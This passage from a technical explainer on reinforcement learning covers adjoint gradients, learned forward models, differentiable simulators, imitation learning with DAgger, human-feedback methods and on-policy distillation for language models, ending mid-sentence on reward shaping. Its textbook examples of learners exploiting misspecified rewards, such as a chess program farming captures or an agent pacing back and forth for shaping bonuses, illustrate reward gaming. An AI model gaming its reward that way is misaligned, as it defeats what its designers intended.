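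A policy like u = −kx also uses the same parameter at every step. At k = 0.5, with the policy's response included, the slope for each push is (2/3)xₜ. Raising k by a small amount δ changes that push by −xₜδ. Multiplying the slope for each push by −xₜ and summing over all steps from x = 1 gives the slope for k, −(2/3)(1 + 1/4 + 1/16 + …) = −0.89. The gradient step that moved k from 0.5 to 0.589 in the guarantees for the linear-quadratic regulator used this slope.

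The adjoint method's computation grows only linearly with the number of steps. One forward and one backward pass give all 6,000 slopes in the earlier example, while changing one action at a time would take 6,000 extra runs. Unlike dynamic programming on a grid, the method doesn't need values for states the system never visits. But it measures the effects of only small changes to one path, so it can miss a better plan that is very different.

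### Learning a model to get the slopes

In *forward modelling*, a learner that doesn't know the dynamics trains a neural network to predict the results of its actions, then backpropagates through that network. Jordan and Jacobs (1989), in *Learning to Control an Unstable System with Forward Modeling*, applied this to balancing a pole on a cart, using only the kind of failure signal that Michie and Chambers had used.

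Their forward model takes the state and the force on the cart and predicts z, the inverse of the time until failure. At the moment of failure z should be 1. At any earlier step, the time left should be one more than at the next step:

1/z(t) = 1/z(t + 1) + 1

If the model predicts 1/9 for the next step, its target for the present step is therefore 1/10. A perfect controller would never fail and would have z = 0, so Jordan and Jacobs treated any prediction above zero as an error. They passed this error back through the model to the force, and then to the controller's weights. This turned the bare failure signal into a direction for changing the force at every step, including steps long before the failure.

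The controller learned to balance the pole in 18 of 20 runs, and the other two got stuck in local minima. Jordan and Jacobs then tested 10,000 weight settings on a regular lattice in a region that contained all the solutions found, and only 15 balanced the pole. Luck could hardly explain the controller's success, so the slopes must have been useful. But the lattice is a weak baseline, since a learner that follows scores also does much better than one that picks weights blindly.

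#### Good predictions with meaningless slopes

Jordan and Jacobs noticed a weakness in their design. The force is a function of the state, so a model given the state can predict failure without using the force. Its predictions may therefore be good even if its weights on the force are arbitrary, but arbitrary weights make the slopes meaningless.

The cart makes it easy to see how bad this can get. If the learner always pushes half the distance, every example in its data has u = −x/2. Here are three formulas for the total cost that fit such data perfectly, with their slopes at x = 1 and u = −0.5:

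| Formula | Predicted cost | Slope for u |
|---|---|---|
| x² + u² + (5/3)(x + u)² (correct) | 1.67 | 0.67 |
| (5/3)x² | 1.67 | 0 |
| (20/3)u² | 1.67 | −6.67 |

Using the correct slope, the learner would push a little harder. Using the second formula, it would not change its push, and using the third, it would push much less. More data from the same policy can't help the learner choose between the formulas, because all three fit that data equally well.

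Jordan and Jacobs found that backpropagation usually produces sensible weights for the force anyway, because the force is correlated with the outcome. They encouraged this by making the learning rate for the force three times as high as the rate for the state. Brody (1991), in *Fast Learning with Predictive Forward Models*, was less satisfied, because the pole-balancer needed between 5,000 and 30,000 failures to learn, even though following a slope should be much faster than searching by trial and error.

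Changing the policy creates new data, but Brody explains that this often fails to correct the slopes. When a wrong slope leads the controller to a new action, the model can fix its prediction there with a small adjustment that leaves the slope wrong. The controller then moves further in the same direction. Eventually the model may predict the cost correctly with a slope of zero, and learning stops far from the optimum. Brody saw networks get stuck this way. Adding noise to the actions breaks the link between state and action, but the model then has to predict the effects of future noise, which takes a long time to learn.

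To fix this, Brody split the model in two. A *world model* predicts the next state from the present state and action, and a second network predicts failure from that next state. The world model doesn't depend on the policy, so Brody could train it beforehand on states and actions from the whole range. In the cart example, the world model would learn that x′ = x + u, and the second network would learn that later costs are (5/3)x′² under the half-distance policy. The policy visits many values of x′, so the data determine the slope of later costs with respect to x′. Multiplying that slope by the slope of x′ with respect to u, then adding the slope of the step's known cost with respect to u, gives the correct 0.67.

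With this change, eight of the eleven networks learned to balance the pole, most of them within 100 to 300 failures, which was about 50 to 100 times faster than before. Training the world model took 200 seconds of simulated time, and the rest of the training took about 400. Brody points out that training the world model requires either a device that can start the system in any state or a long period of random actions, and that both become harder with more state variables.

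### Differentiating a critic

Many current algorithms still use a single network that maps a state and an action to a predicted total score. Such a critic gives slopes without a model of the dynamics, since it predicts how much reward will follow but not where the system will go. *Deterministic Policy Gradient Algorithms* (2014) established that, for a policy without randomness, the policy gradient is the average slope of the action-value function. *A Succinct Summary of Reinforcement Learning* (2023) gives the update as

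θ ← θ + α ∇π(x) ∇ᵤQ(x, u), with u = π(x)

The last factor gives the direction in which to change the action, and ∇π(x) converts it into a change in the policy's parameters. The learner collects data with a noisy version of the policy, so the data include more than one action in similar states. That reduces the problem that Jordan and Jacobs described, but the critic still learns from errors in its predictions, not in its slopes.

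A critic can predict cost accurately and still get the slope badly wrong. Suppose its estimate for the cart is off by 0.01 sin(1000u). The predicted cost is never off by more than 0.01, but the slope can be off by as much as 10, about three times the true slope of 3.236, so the policy may well move the wrong way.

*Soft Deterministic Policy Gradient with Gaussian Smoothing* (2026) found similar irregularities in a toy problem with one state, a continuous action and a reward that changes in jumps, and it smooths them with Gaussian noise. In the ripple example, averaging over nearby pushes with a standard deviation of just 0.01 would remove almost all the error. *Distributional value gradients for stochastic environments* (2026) instead trains the critic's slope directly by including it in the training objective. It builds on the argument in *How to Learn a Useful Critic?* (2020) that low prediction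 error doesn't guarantee that a critic can guide the policy.

The problem is worse when the learner has only a fixed set of data, which may not include the actions its policy now chooses. *Q-learning with Adjoint Matching* (2026) trains *flow policies*, which turn random noise into an action through a series of small steps. It uses an adjoint equation to carry the critic's slope back through those steps. A follow-up, *Q-Learning with Scalar Adjoint Matching* (2026), found that a simpler version worked poorly on its own, especially in tasks where a robot handles objects. It attributes this to the critic's errors at the policy's own action, and adds a penalty when the critic rates that action above the one in the data.

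A critic is unnecessary if the reward is a known, differentiable function of the action. *An Invitation to Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2023) points out that using −(u − u*)² as the reward turns this method into ordinary supervised regression. The slope, 2(u* − u), then indicates both the direction and the distance to the correct action, u*. But defining that reward requires knowing u*.

### Differentiable simulators

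A *differentiable simulator* calculates the slopes of its own dynamics, so a learner can backpropagate the reward through a simulated run. On the cart, with the same random pushes of size 0.1 as before, each trial gives a slope of 3.236 + 0.52e, so three trials instead of 210 are enough for an accuracy of about 10%. The method already works well for systems that don't touch anything. *DiffContact* (2026) cites quadrotor policies that engineers trained in differentiable flight models and transferred to real aircraft. Walking and handling objects are harder, because the forces change abruptly when two surfaces meet.

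#### Jumps that the slopes miss

*Do Differentiable Simulators Give Better Policy Gradients?* (Suh, Simchowitz and colleagues, 2022) showed that exact slopes can give a wrong policy gradient. Its simplest case is an outcome that jumps from 0 to 1 at a threshold, as when a ball either clears a wall or doesn't. Suppose a learner aims exactly at the threshold and adds noise with a standard deviation of 0.1. Aiming slightly higher improves its average result at a rate of about 4 per unit. Yet the slope of every run is zero, because a tiny change almost never moves a given ball across the threshold, so averaging more runs still gives zero. An estimate based on the runs' scores instead of their slopes is noisy but correct on average.

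One might replace the jump with a steep ramp, which has a slope everywhere. If the ramp is 0.001 wide, about 0.4% of the runs land on it, each with a slope of 1,000, and the average slope is right again. But in a batch of 100 runs, there is a 67% chance that none lands on the ramp. The learner then gets 100 identical zeros, which look like a very precise estimate. Suh and colleagues call this *empirical bias*.

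This is awkward for methods that combine the two kinds of estimate according to their variances. A standard choice is to give the slope-based estimate the weight

V₀ / (V₀ + V₁)

where V₀ is the variance of the score-based estimate and V₁ that of the slope-based one. On the smooth cart this weight is about 99%, as it should be. On the ramp it is 100% whenever the batch happens to miss the steep part. Suh and colleagues therefore reduced the weight when the two estimates disagreed too much. In a tennis task, a policy trained on slopes alone missed many of the balls, while the combined method learned to return them.

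Onoda, Parmas and colleagues (2026), in *Does "Do Differentiable Simulators Give Better Policy Gradients?" Give Better Policy Gradients?*, repeated these experiments. They confirmed the bias in the tasks built to show it, but found that the 2022 method needed a threshold from 0.005 to 100 million, depending on the task. They then tried three standard benchmarks, making the contacts 10 times stiffer than usual in one and 50 times stiffer in another. There, weighting by variance at each step and for each action worked well without any check for jumps. On these benchmarks, noise seems to be the main problem and bias a minor one.

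#### Wrong slopes at a bounce

Jumps can also come from the simulator's time steps. *Differentiable Simulation of Hard Contacts with Soft Gradients for Learning and Control* (Paulus, Geist and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a point that moves down at constant speed, bounces off a surface and moves up again. If the point starts slightly higher, it hits the surface later and ends lower by the same amount, so the slope of final height against starting height should be −1. But a basic simulator reverses the velocity only at the end of a time step. A tiny change in starting height doesn't change which step that is, so the whole path shifts up by the same amount and the calculated slope is +1.

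Smaller steps help if the simulator treats the surface as a stiff spring, as the popular simulator MuJoCo does in effect, but they don't correct the sign for a perfectly elastic bounce. Tiny steps throughout would be too slow, so Paulus and colleagues shorten them only when the estimated error is large.

Their simulator also handles objects that don't touch. If a billiard shot misses the black ball, a small change in the shot has no effect on that ball, so the true slope is zero and doesn't show how to improve the shot. The simulator therefore adds weak forces between separated objects, but only when it calculates slopes. The simulated motion stays realistic, and the calculated slope, which deliberately differs from the true one, indicates how to change the shot.

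#### Slopes that explode

The backward recursion multiplies by ∂f/∂x at every step. For the system x′ = 2x + u with fixed pushes, that factor is 2, so a change in the first state grows about a billionfold in 30 steps. In a *chaotic* system, small changes grow this way even though the motion stays within bounds. Suh and colleagues showed this with a double pendulum. Over long runs, slope-based estimates became noisier than score-based ones, whose variance doesn't depend on the size of the slopes.

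Stiff contacts have a similar effect. In a task where one block pushes another, slopes worked better than scores with a soft spring between the blocks, and worse with a spring 100 times as stiff. Softening every contact in training can help, but the resulting policy may fail outside the simulator it was trained in. *Bundled Contact Gradients* (Aditya, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) trained a simulated humanoid to run, jump, fight and dance, and then tested the policies in MuJoCo. The robot fell in every test after training with the softest contacts, but never fell after training with contacts six times as stiff.

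Aditya and colleagues make training possible with stiff contacts by simulating ten slightly different versions of each contact and averaging them. Their method needed less than a tenth as many samples as PPO (proximal policy optimization), a widely used score-based method, and its policies also worked on a real robot. PPO had a slightly lower tracking error on the jump, but its robot kept both feet on the ground. The averaging adds computation, and the user has to choose how much the ten versions differ.

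Lu and Chen (2026) examined more closely which slopes explode in *∇Mimic*. They trained a humanoid to imitate 40 recorded motions and compared the simulator's exact slopes with those of a learned model. The two agreed well on most samples and differed mainly on the largest slopes, which the learned model damped. Without special treatment, a single exact slope could be more than 10²⁴ times the typical one. An earlier method that limits only the size of the whole batch's gradient failed, because shrinking that gradient to offset one enormous sample also shrinks the other samples' contributions to almost nothing.

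Lu and Chen instead limit each sample's slope to three times the median of its batch. They then use the slopes g to construct a target for every action:

target = u + δ g / RMS(g)

RMS(g) is the typical size of the slopes, and δ sets the typical change in the action. The policy learns from these target actions by supervised regression, as if a teacher had provided them. But the targets are only slightly better than the policy's current actions, and the learner needs new ones after every update.

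In 5.3 minutes on one graphics processor, the method matched the score that a leading learned-model method was reported to reach after three hours. PPO was still well below that score after six hours. Part of the speed comes from a new simulator that Lu and Chen wrote for this one robot. The limit on each sample is also essential, since every training run of the final version collapsed without it.

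Imitating a recorded motion is also a favourable task, because the reward changes smoothly and nearly always indicates which way to move. If the only reward comes several seconds later, the slopes have to pass through hundreds of steps and may explode. A learner can use shorter runs and let a critic estimate the rest, but the critic's errors then affect what it learns. With runs of 16 steps, the critic's estimates diverged within minutes. Runs of 64 steps worked best, and runs of 128 were stable but slow. Lu and Chen concede that slopes may not be worth computing when rewards are sparse and far away.

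## Learning from a teacher's actions and corrections

Instruction lets a learner switch to the correct action at once, but only in states where the teacher has given one. Barto and Dietterich illustrate this limit with a car on a highway. An expert drives while the learner records each position on the road and the expert's steering action, then fits a function to these pairs by supervised learning. Engineers call this *behavioural cloning*. If the learner then drives and a small mistake takes its right wheels off the road, it could easily crash, because the expert never left the road and the data contain no example of how to steer back. The learner might match the expert in 99.99% of the states that the expert visits and still crash, because its mistakes change which states it meets next.

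### How fast mistakes add up

Suppose a copy errs with probability ε at each step in familiar states, and that every action after its first mistake is wrong. Over T steps, it takes about T²ε/2 wrong actions on average, as long as Tε is small. With ε = 0.0001 and T = 1,000, that is about 50. If the copy could return to familiar states after each mistake, the average would be 0.1.

Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010), in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, give the general bound. If each step costs between 0 and 1, then

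J(copy) ≤ J(teacher) + T²ε

J is the total cost over T steps, and ε is the copy's error rate on the teacher's states. In some problems the cost does grow this fast, so no proof could remove the square.

More demonstrations don't necessarily help. In one experiment by Ross and colleagues, a person steered a kart around a floating track in a racing game, and a linear controller learned from those laps to steer using the game's images. The controller kept driving off the track no matter how many laps it learned from, because the laps were all very similar and showed little about recovering from mistakes. According to Barto and Dietterich, the ALVINN self-driving project of 1991 addressed this problem by adding artificial examples in which the car was far off the road.

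*DAgger*, short for "dataset aggregation", gets the missing examples from the learner's own driving:

1. The teacher controls the system, and the learner trains on the teacher's actions.
2. The learner takes control, and the teacher names the action it would take in each state that comes up.
3. The learner adds these answers to all the earlier data and trains again.
4. After repeating steps 2 and 3 many times, the learner keeps the policy that does best on validation runs.

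To see why this helps, imagine handing control from the teacher to the learner one step at a time. Each extra step under the learner's control adds the difference between the values of the two actions, assuming that the teacher takes over afterwards. The difference is zero when the actions agree. If it is never more than M when they disagree,

J(learner) ≤ J(teacher) + MTε

where ε is now the error rate on the learner's own states.

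The cart gives a check on this argument. A push that misses the optimal one by e adds 2.618e² to the total cost if optimal pushes follow. The half-distance policy misses by 0.118x at every step. From x = 1, the additions come to

2.618 × 0.118² × (1 + 1/4 + 1/16 + …) ≈ 0.049

This is the difference between the policy's total cost, 1.667, and the optimum, 1.618.

The bound grows linearly with T only if M doesn't grow with T, so the teacher must be able to recover from the learner's mistakes. If one wrong turn sends the car over a cliff, M can be as large as T, and the bound again grows with T². DAgger also needs a training method whose average loss over the rounds approaches that of the best single policy in hindsight. Some policy the learner can represent must imitate the teacher well on all the collected states, including those reached through the learner's mistakes. The number of rounds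 the theorem requires grows roughly as MT with unlimited data per round, and as M²T² with only a few runs per round.

In practice, far fewer rounds can be enough. On the kart track, with one lap of about 1,000 examples per round, a kart trained with DAgger almost never fell off after five rounds and never did after 15. A kart trained with an earlier method, which mixed old and new policies at random, still fell off about twice per lap after 20 rounds.

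### Controllers as teachers

An optimal controller can supply the correct action for thousands of states, a task that would soon tire a person. On the cart, the formula −0.618x gives the correct push from any position the learner reaches. People usually train a copy of a working controller because the original is too slow to run in real time or needs information that won't be available later.

In Ross and colleagues' second game, Super Mario Bros., the teacher was a near-optimal planner that could read the game's internal state and simulate future actions exactly. The learner had only features of the screen and Mario's recent actions. A learner trained only on the planner's demonstrations often got stuck against obstacles, because the planner always jumped well before reaching them and so never demonstrated how to get unstuck. With DAgger, the learner reached those positions itself and was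 trained on the actions the planner would take there. It travelled about 3,000 units per stage, in stages 4,200 to 4,300 units long. Letting the planner make some of the decisions in the early rounds improved the distance slightly, from 2,980 to 3,030 units.

In 2013, Sergey Levine and Vladlen Koltun introduced *guided policy search*, an early way to train a neural network with such a teacher. An optimiser uses a model to find good sequences of actions, and the network learns from them. Later versions also penalise the optimiser for choosing actions unlike the network's, so the teacher adapts to what the network can do. Lu and Chen's 2026 humanoid learner also trains on target actions derived from a model, but its simulator supplies small improvements to the policy's own actions instead of complete plans.

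A teacher that knows more than the student can give correct instructions that don't help the student. Suppose the cart's motor is wired normally half the time and backwards the other half, and only the teacher knows which. At x = 1 the teacher pushes −0.618 or +0.618, depending on the wiring. A student that minimises its squared error learns the average, which is 0, so the cart never moves and the cost grows forever. A tiny test push would reveal the wiring, and the total cost would then be about 2.62. The teacher already knows the wiring, so it never demonstrates a test push. A learner that received costs instead of instructions could discover that a test push lowers the total cost.

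### Scores and corrections from people

People can also watch a learner and comment on what it does. *Reinforcement Learning with Human Advice* (Najar and Chetouani, 2020) distinguishes *evaluative feedback*, such as "good" or "wrong", from *corrective feedback*, which implies that the action was wrong and indicates the right one. Evaluative feedback is often easier for the trainer to give, because someone who can't do a task may still recognise when a robot does it well.

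A trainer's score for an action usually includes the trainer's view of where the action will lead, so adding up scores over time like ordinary rewards can mislead the learner. Suppose the cart is at 4, and the trainer gives +1 for any push towards the target at 0. Four pushes of −1 earn 4 points and a single push of −4 earns only one, so a learner that maximises its total will choose the smaller pushes. *Recent Advances in Leveraging Human Guidance for Sequential Decision-Making Tasks* (Zhang, Torabi and colleagues, 2021) reports that some trainers also reward good actions and ignore bad ones. With such a trainer, the cart could roll back and forth between 0 and 1 forever, earning a point each time it returns to 0. Setting the discount factor to zero prevents both problems, because the learner then treats each score as the whole value of an action. Dorigo and Colombetti took this approach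 in 1994.

TAMER, which Knox and Stone developed in the late 2000s, makes a similar assumption. It uses least squares to fit a function Ĥ(x, u) to all the scores so far, then takes the action with the highest predicted score. Zhang and colleagues interpret the score as the action value under a policy the trainer has in mind. On this reading, the score for an action shouldn't depend on what the learner usually does.

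People don't always score that way. A trainer may praise a learner for doing slightly better than usual, then stop once the improvement has become routine. *Towards Interactive Reinforcement Learning with Intrinsic Feedback* (2021) describes an experiment in which people watched a series of good, average and bad policies, and their scores depended on what they had watched before. This is a problem for TAMER because its estimate for a good action falls when the trainer stops praising it.

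COACH (convergent actor-critic by humans) instead treats the score as the action's advantage over the policy's average. *Interactive Learning from Policy-Dependent Human Feedback* (2017), which introduced the method, argues that the advantage captures several ways people train. If a cart following the half-distance policy pushes −2.5 from 4 instead of −2, its total cost falls from 26.7 to 26.0, an advantage of about 0.7. Once the cart always pushes five eighths of the distance, the same push has an advantage of zero, which matches a trainer who has stopped praising it.

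The learner can therefore put the trainer's score f straight into the policy gradient, without a critic:

θ ← θ + α f ∇ln π(u | x)

In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Policy-Dependent Human Feedback* (2019), the trainer's feedback, f, is −1, 0 or 1. The learner has to allow for the trainer's reaction time, or it will apply the feedback to the wrong action. The original experiments used a delay of 0.2 seconds, and the 2019 experiments used just over a second.

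In *Convergence of a Human-in-the-Loop Policy-Gradient Algorithm With Eligibility Trace*, Shah, Halpern and colleagues (2021) found that COACH can behave suboptimally whether the trainer's scores represent rewards, advantages or the quality of the policy, but they proved that an episodic variant converges in all three cases. A trainer's silence is also ambiguous. In one experiment that Zhang and colleagues describe, researchers changed what trainers meant by silence just by changing their instructions.

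#### Corrections against scores

In COACH (corrective advice communicated by humans), a different method with the same acronym, the trainer gives only a direction for changing the action, such as "push harder". *Continuous Control for High-Dimensional State Spaces* (2019) explains that this method learns a policy directly, without a reward or value function. Because a direction doesn't determine how far to change the action, the method also trains a second function to predict the trainer's corrections and uses those predictions to set the size of each change.

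Chisari, Welschehold and colleagues (2022), in *Correct Me if I am Wrong*, compared scores with corrections on four simulated robot tasks, with 12 people as trainers. Every interactive method began with 10 demonstrations and then had about 20 minutes of training. The figures are average success rates:

| Training | Close microwave | Push button | Lift lid | Unplug charger |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 demonstrations only | 78% | 25% | 28% | 20% |
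| 100 demonstrations only | 88% | 80% | 56% | 74% |
| Scores | 81% | 41% | 42% | 32% |
| Corrections (HG-DAgger) | 74% | 80% | 71% | 66% |
| Corrections, plus all uncorrected actions | 88% | 92% | 80% | 81% |
| Corrections, plus uncorrected actions that the trainer approved | 92% | 94% | 91% | 90% |

In HG-DAgger, the person decides when to take over, and the learner keeps only the corrected actions. Corrections did far better than scores on three of the four tasks. Scores were still useful alongside corrections, because trainers could use them to discard actions they didn't know how to fix, for instance after the robot knocked an object out of reach.

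The comparison puts scores at a slight disadvantage because the learner copied the actions that the trainer approved and ignored the rest, as the reward-inaction rule does, so it never learned to avoid a bad action. The results also varied widely between users. On the lid task, the standard deviation for scores was 41 percentage points, nearly as large as the average.

### Three ways to train a language model

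A language model writes one *token*, a word or piece of a word, at a time. The state is the prompt plus the text so far, and the action is the next token. We know the dynamics exactly, since each action just adds a token to the text, but it is hard to find out which tokens are good.

In *supervised fine-tuning*, the model learns to reproduce text from a person or a stronger model. This is behavioural cloning. *Extremely Sparse Supervision Incentivizes Reasoning Ability* (2026) derives it from *distillation*, which makes a student's probabilities match a teacher's. Let q(v) and p(v) be the probabilities that the teacher and the student give to token v. The mismatch at one position is

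Σ q(v) [ ln q(v) − ln p(v) ]

If the teacher samples a token v, the bracket estimates this sum. Since ln q(v) doesn't depend on the student, minimising the estimate means minimising −ln p(v), the usual loss in fine-tuning. The student learns from the teacher's token at every position, but only in texts that the teacher wrote. If the student makes an early mistake when writing its own text, it has to continue from a text unlike any it was trained on.

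Reinforcement learning scores the student's own text. A program may check the final answer to a mathematics problem, or a *preference model* may produce the score. A preference model is a network that people's choices between outputs have trained to predict which output they would prefer. In a common version that Zhang and colleagues describe, the probability of preferring output A to output B is

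e^(r(A)) / (e^(r(A)) + e^(r(B)))

where r is the total reward that the model assigns to an output. Either way, the student usually gets a single score for a response that may run to thousands of tokens.

*On-policy distillation* combines the student's own text with feedback on every token. The student writes a response, and the teacher computes how probable each token was, given the text before it. The token's score is

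ln q(v) − ln p(v)

If the student assigns a token 50% probability and the teacher assigns it 5%, the score is −2.3. Averaged over the student's choices, the score is never above zero, and it is zero only when the student and teacher assign the same probabilities.

| Method | Who writes the text | What the student receives |
|---|---|---|
| Supervised fine-tuning | Teacher | The teacher's token at every position |
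| Reinforcement learning | Student | Usually one score per response |
| On-policy distillation | Student | A score for every token |

On-policy distillation resembles DAgger, since the teacher responds to states that the student reached. But a score for the chosen token, such as −2.3, doesn't indicate which token would have been better, so it is evaluation by Sutton and Barto's definition. If the teacher instead supplies its probabilities for every possible token, the feedback is instruction, because it doesn't depend on which token the student chose. According to *Rethinking On-Policy Distillation of Large Language Models* (2026), most earlier work scores only the chosen token.

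#### What the experiments cost

The *Qwen3 Technical Report* (2025), on a family of models from the Chinese company Alibaba, compared two ways to continue training the same fine-tuned student. AIME 2024 is a set of 30 competition mathematics problems, and GPQA-Diamond is a set of difficult science questions.

| Training | GPU hours | AIME 2024 | GPQA-Diamond |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | not given | 55.0% | 55.6% |
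| Reinforcement learning | 17,920 | 67.6% | 61.3% |
| On-policy distillation | 1,800 | 74.4% | 63.3% |

Distillation achieved better results than reinforcement learning with a tenth of the computing time. It also raised the chance that at least one of 64 attempts would succeed, while the latter did not. But the 1,800 hours don't include the computing time used to make the teacher, and Qwen's teachers had gone through reinforcement learning themselves.

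*On-Policy Distillation*, an October 2025 report from the American AI company Thinking Machines, included a similar test. A student with 8 billion parameters scored 60% on AIME 2024 after fine-tuning on 400,000 prompts. On-policy distillation then raised its score to 70% in about 150 steps. The company extrapolated that fine-tuning alone would have needed about two million prompts to reach 70%. By that estimate, distillation used 9 times less compute if the teacher's texts already existed, and about 30 times less if they had to be generated. Both figures depend on the fivefold extrapolation, which the company did not test by running the training but considers generous to fine-tuning.

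A second experiment better isolates the value of feedback on every token. Thinking Machines trained the 8-billion-parameter base model with reinforcement learning for 70 steps, then used the result as the teacher for a fresh copy of the same base model. The copy matched the teacher in under 10 steps. Including savings from shorter texts and smaller batches, it needed 50 to 100 times less computation than the reinforcement learning run. In another run, the student made 5,120 scored attempts at a single mathematics problem and still came close to the teacher on AIME 2024. Training on one problem with a score only for the final answer would often just lead a model to memorise that answer.

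Adding teachers can increase training time only modestly. *Weak-to-Strong On-Policy Distillation* (2026) replaced a single small teacher with three fixed models, two of them the same size as the original teacher and one twice as large. The time per training step rose by 20%, from 868 to 1,043 seconds, because generating the student's text takes up most of each step.

#### Where token scores fall short

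A student gets scores only for the tokens it writes, so it gets almost no feedback on a useful token that it almost never writes. This is the exploration problem again, and a good reason to begin with fine-tuning, as both Qwen and Thinking Machines did. Fine-tuning can make new tokens likely, and on-policy distillation can then teach the student which ones to use.

Each token's score also ignores the token's effect on later text, because Thinking Machines used a discount factor of zero. The company concedes that a positive factor would be more correct mathematically, but it found no benefit in practice. In one example, a student treated a question about ice cubes in a frying pan as plain arithmetic and overlooked that they would melt. The teacher's scores penalised the phrases that led the student to the wrong final answer but not the answer itself, which was predictable from those phrases.

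*Step-Level On-Policy Distillation* (Sun, Liu and colleagues, 2026) objects that scoring tokens one at a time gives only fragmented corrections and never a complete route back from a mistake. Its method supervises the student's text in longer steps, and the paper reports that this substantially outperforms both fine-tuning and ordinary on-policy distillation on reasoning and agent tasks. *Unmasking On-Policy Distillation* (Armandpour, Ilhan and colleagues) says it remains unclear when feedback on every token helps and when it hurts.

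Copying can make a model worse even when it copies itself, as Thinking Machines found when a model fine-tuned on samples of its own text became worse at following instructions. On average, imitating itself shouldn't change a model. But every finite batch differs a little from the average, so the first update moves the model slightly, and from then on the stored texts come from an older policy. In on-policy distillation, the student keeps writing new text and a fixed teacher scores it, so the scores can correct this drift. Thinking Machines used this method to repair an assistant that had lost some of its instruction-following ability while learning internal documents. With the original model as the teacher, the assistant's score on an instruction-following test rose from 79% to 83%, close to the original 85%, and it kept its new knowledge.

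### When a score can lead past the teacher

A perfect copy of the half-distance policy has the same total cost as its teacher, 26.7 from x = 4. A learner that receives the actual costs can reduce this to 25.9. A score for results doesn't depend on what the teacher would have done, so it can reward an action that the teacher would not take.

Barto and Dietterich point to TD-Gammon, a backgammon program that learned from the results of its games, after which human experts changed how they played certain positions. Zhang and colleagues cite a Go program that learned from scratch and beat an earlier one that had started by imitating experts. Language models can also improve by learning from results. The largest Qwen3 model went from 70.1% to 85.1% on AIME 2024 over 170 steps of reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers.

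A learner that imitates its teacher can surpass the teacher in one limited way, by averaging out random mistakes, as the tally of an unreliable teacher's votes did. But averaging cannot remove a mistake that the teacher makes consistently.

A score that measures agreement with the teacher has the same ceiling as an instruction. In on-policy distillation, the score is highest when the student's probabilities equal the teacher's, so any departure lowers it, even one that leads to a better answer. In the Qwen3 comparison, the student reached 74.4%, while both of Qwen's teacher models scored above 81%.

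Zhang and colleagues describe learners that outperformed the people who had trained them with scores. This is possible because judging a performance can be easier than giving one, but the trainer's ability to recognise an improvement still limits how far the learner can progress.

A score also can't help a learner that never succeeds. Chisari and colleagues tried two standard reinforcement learning methods on their robot tasks without demonstrations, rewarding only success, and neither method solved any of the tasks. If a language model solves a problem once in 10,000 attempts, a batch of 64 attempts has a 0.6% chance of containing a success. In the other batches, all 64 scores are equal, so the learner has nothing to compare. A few demonstrations, even from a mediocre demonstrator, can raise the success rate enough for the scores to become useful.

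*Learning beyond Teacher* (2026) tries to pass the teacher without a separate score for results. It compares the teacher with a reference model, such as the same teacher before reinforcement learning, and extrapolates from the difference. In a simple form, the student aims for probabilities proportional to

r(v) [ q(v)/r(v) ]^λ

where r(v) is the reference model's probability. With λ = 1, the target is just the teacher. Suppose there are two possible tokens, and training raised the teacher's probability of the right one from 40% to 60%. With λ = 2, the student aims for 77%. If training had instead lowered it from 60% to 40%, the student would aim for 23%, and nothing in the teacher's probabilities would reveal the mistake.

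## How the reward or cost function fixes the optimal policy

A learner can outperform its teacher only if something other than the teacher's actions defines good performance. In reinforcement learning and optimal control, the reward or cost function does this. For a given system, the designer's choice of this function and a discount factor determines the optimal policy, apart from ties. To see the effect of changing the reward alone, suppose that the learner always finds the optimal policy for its reward.

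Sutton and Barto advise designers to use the reward to specify what the learner should achieve, not how. A chess program should get its reward for winning, not for taking pieces, because it might otherwise find a way to take pieces and lose the game. If a win is worth 1, a loss 0 and each captured piece 0.1, a loss after taking 14 pieces earns 1.4, which is more than the 1.3 for a win after taking three. Sutton and Barto would put knowledge about how to play into the initial policy or value estimates instead.

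Rewarding only the goal can fail to favor reaching it quickly. In one of their exercises, a robot gets a reward of 1 for escaping from a maze and 0 otherwise, with no discount. Every policy that eventually gets out earns exactly 1, however long it takes. With a reward of −1 per step, or a discount factor below 1, faster escapes would earn more.

### The price of effort

The cart's cost had equal weights on distance and effort. Now let the designer choose the price r of effort:

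cost = x² + ru²

The Riccati calculation goes through as before and gives the optimal policy u = −Kx, with

K = 2 / (1 + √(1 + 4r))

| r | K | First push from 4 | Steps to get within 0.1 of the target | Sum of x² | Sum of u² |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.92 | −3.66 | 2 | 16.1 | 13.5 |
| 1 | 0.62 | −2.47 | 4 | 18.7 | 7.2 |
| 10 | 0.27 | −1.08 | 12 | 34.2 | 2.5 |

Each of these policies is optimal for its own cost, so optimality doesn't determine which one to use. The choice of r doesn't have to be very precise, because raising it a hundredfold reduces K by a factor of only 3.4.

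*Linear, Quadratic Optimum Control*, a textbook chapter, says that a quadratic cost is rarely what the designer really wants. The real objective is often impossible to write down, and when it can be written down, it is usually impossible to solve for the best policy. The quadratic cost is a compromise that a computer can solve, and the chapter tells designers not to feel guilty about using it.

The chapter also says that predicting what a given set of weights will do is impractical in a system with many variables. It recommends computing the controllers for a range of weights, simulating each one, and keeping the one whose behaviour comes closest to the design objectives. With a dozen or more combinations, this takes a few hours. If the simulated system moves too fast, for example, the designer can add a penalty on velocity and try again.

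A common first guess is to divide each variable by the largest value the designer would tolerate. If the cart may be up to 4 from the target and pushes may be up to 2 in size, this gives x²/16 + u²/4, which has the same best policy as x² + 4u². Its K is 0.39, so the first push from 4 is −1.56. That leaves some force unused, so the designer might lower r from 4 to 2, which makes K 0.5 and the first push −2.

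A program can take over part of this loop. Schoellig and colleagues describe *Bayesian optimisation*, which fits a statistical model to the results of a few runs on the real machine and uses that model to choose the next settings to try. A person still has to define the performance measure that the program optimises.

### A bonus for getting closer

Some changes to a reward have no effect on the best policy. Multiplying every reward by the same positive number is the simplest, since it multiplies every total too. The costs x² + u² and 10x² + 10u² have the same best policy, and only the ratio of the weights matters. (A real learner may notice the difference, because larger rewards mean larger gradient steps.)

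Adding rewards, known as *reward shaping*, is riskier. Designers often want to add them because a learner rewarded only at the goal may take a very long time to find it. For example, a learner might start in a corridor three steps from a goal worth 1, with a discount factor of 0.9. It can step forwards or back, and the run ends at the goal. Walking straight there earns the reward on the third step, for a return of 0.9² = 0.81.

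To help, the designer adds a bonus of 1 for every step that brings the learner nearer. Walking to the goal is now worth

1 + 0.9 + 0.81 + 0.81 = 3.52

But a learner that steps forwards and back forever gets the bonus on every other step:

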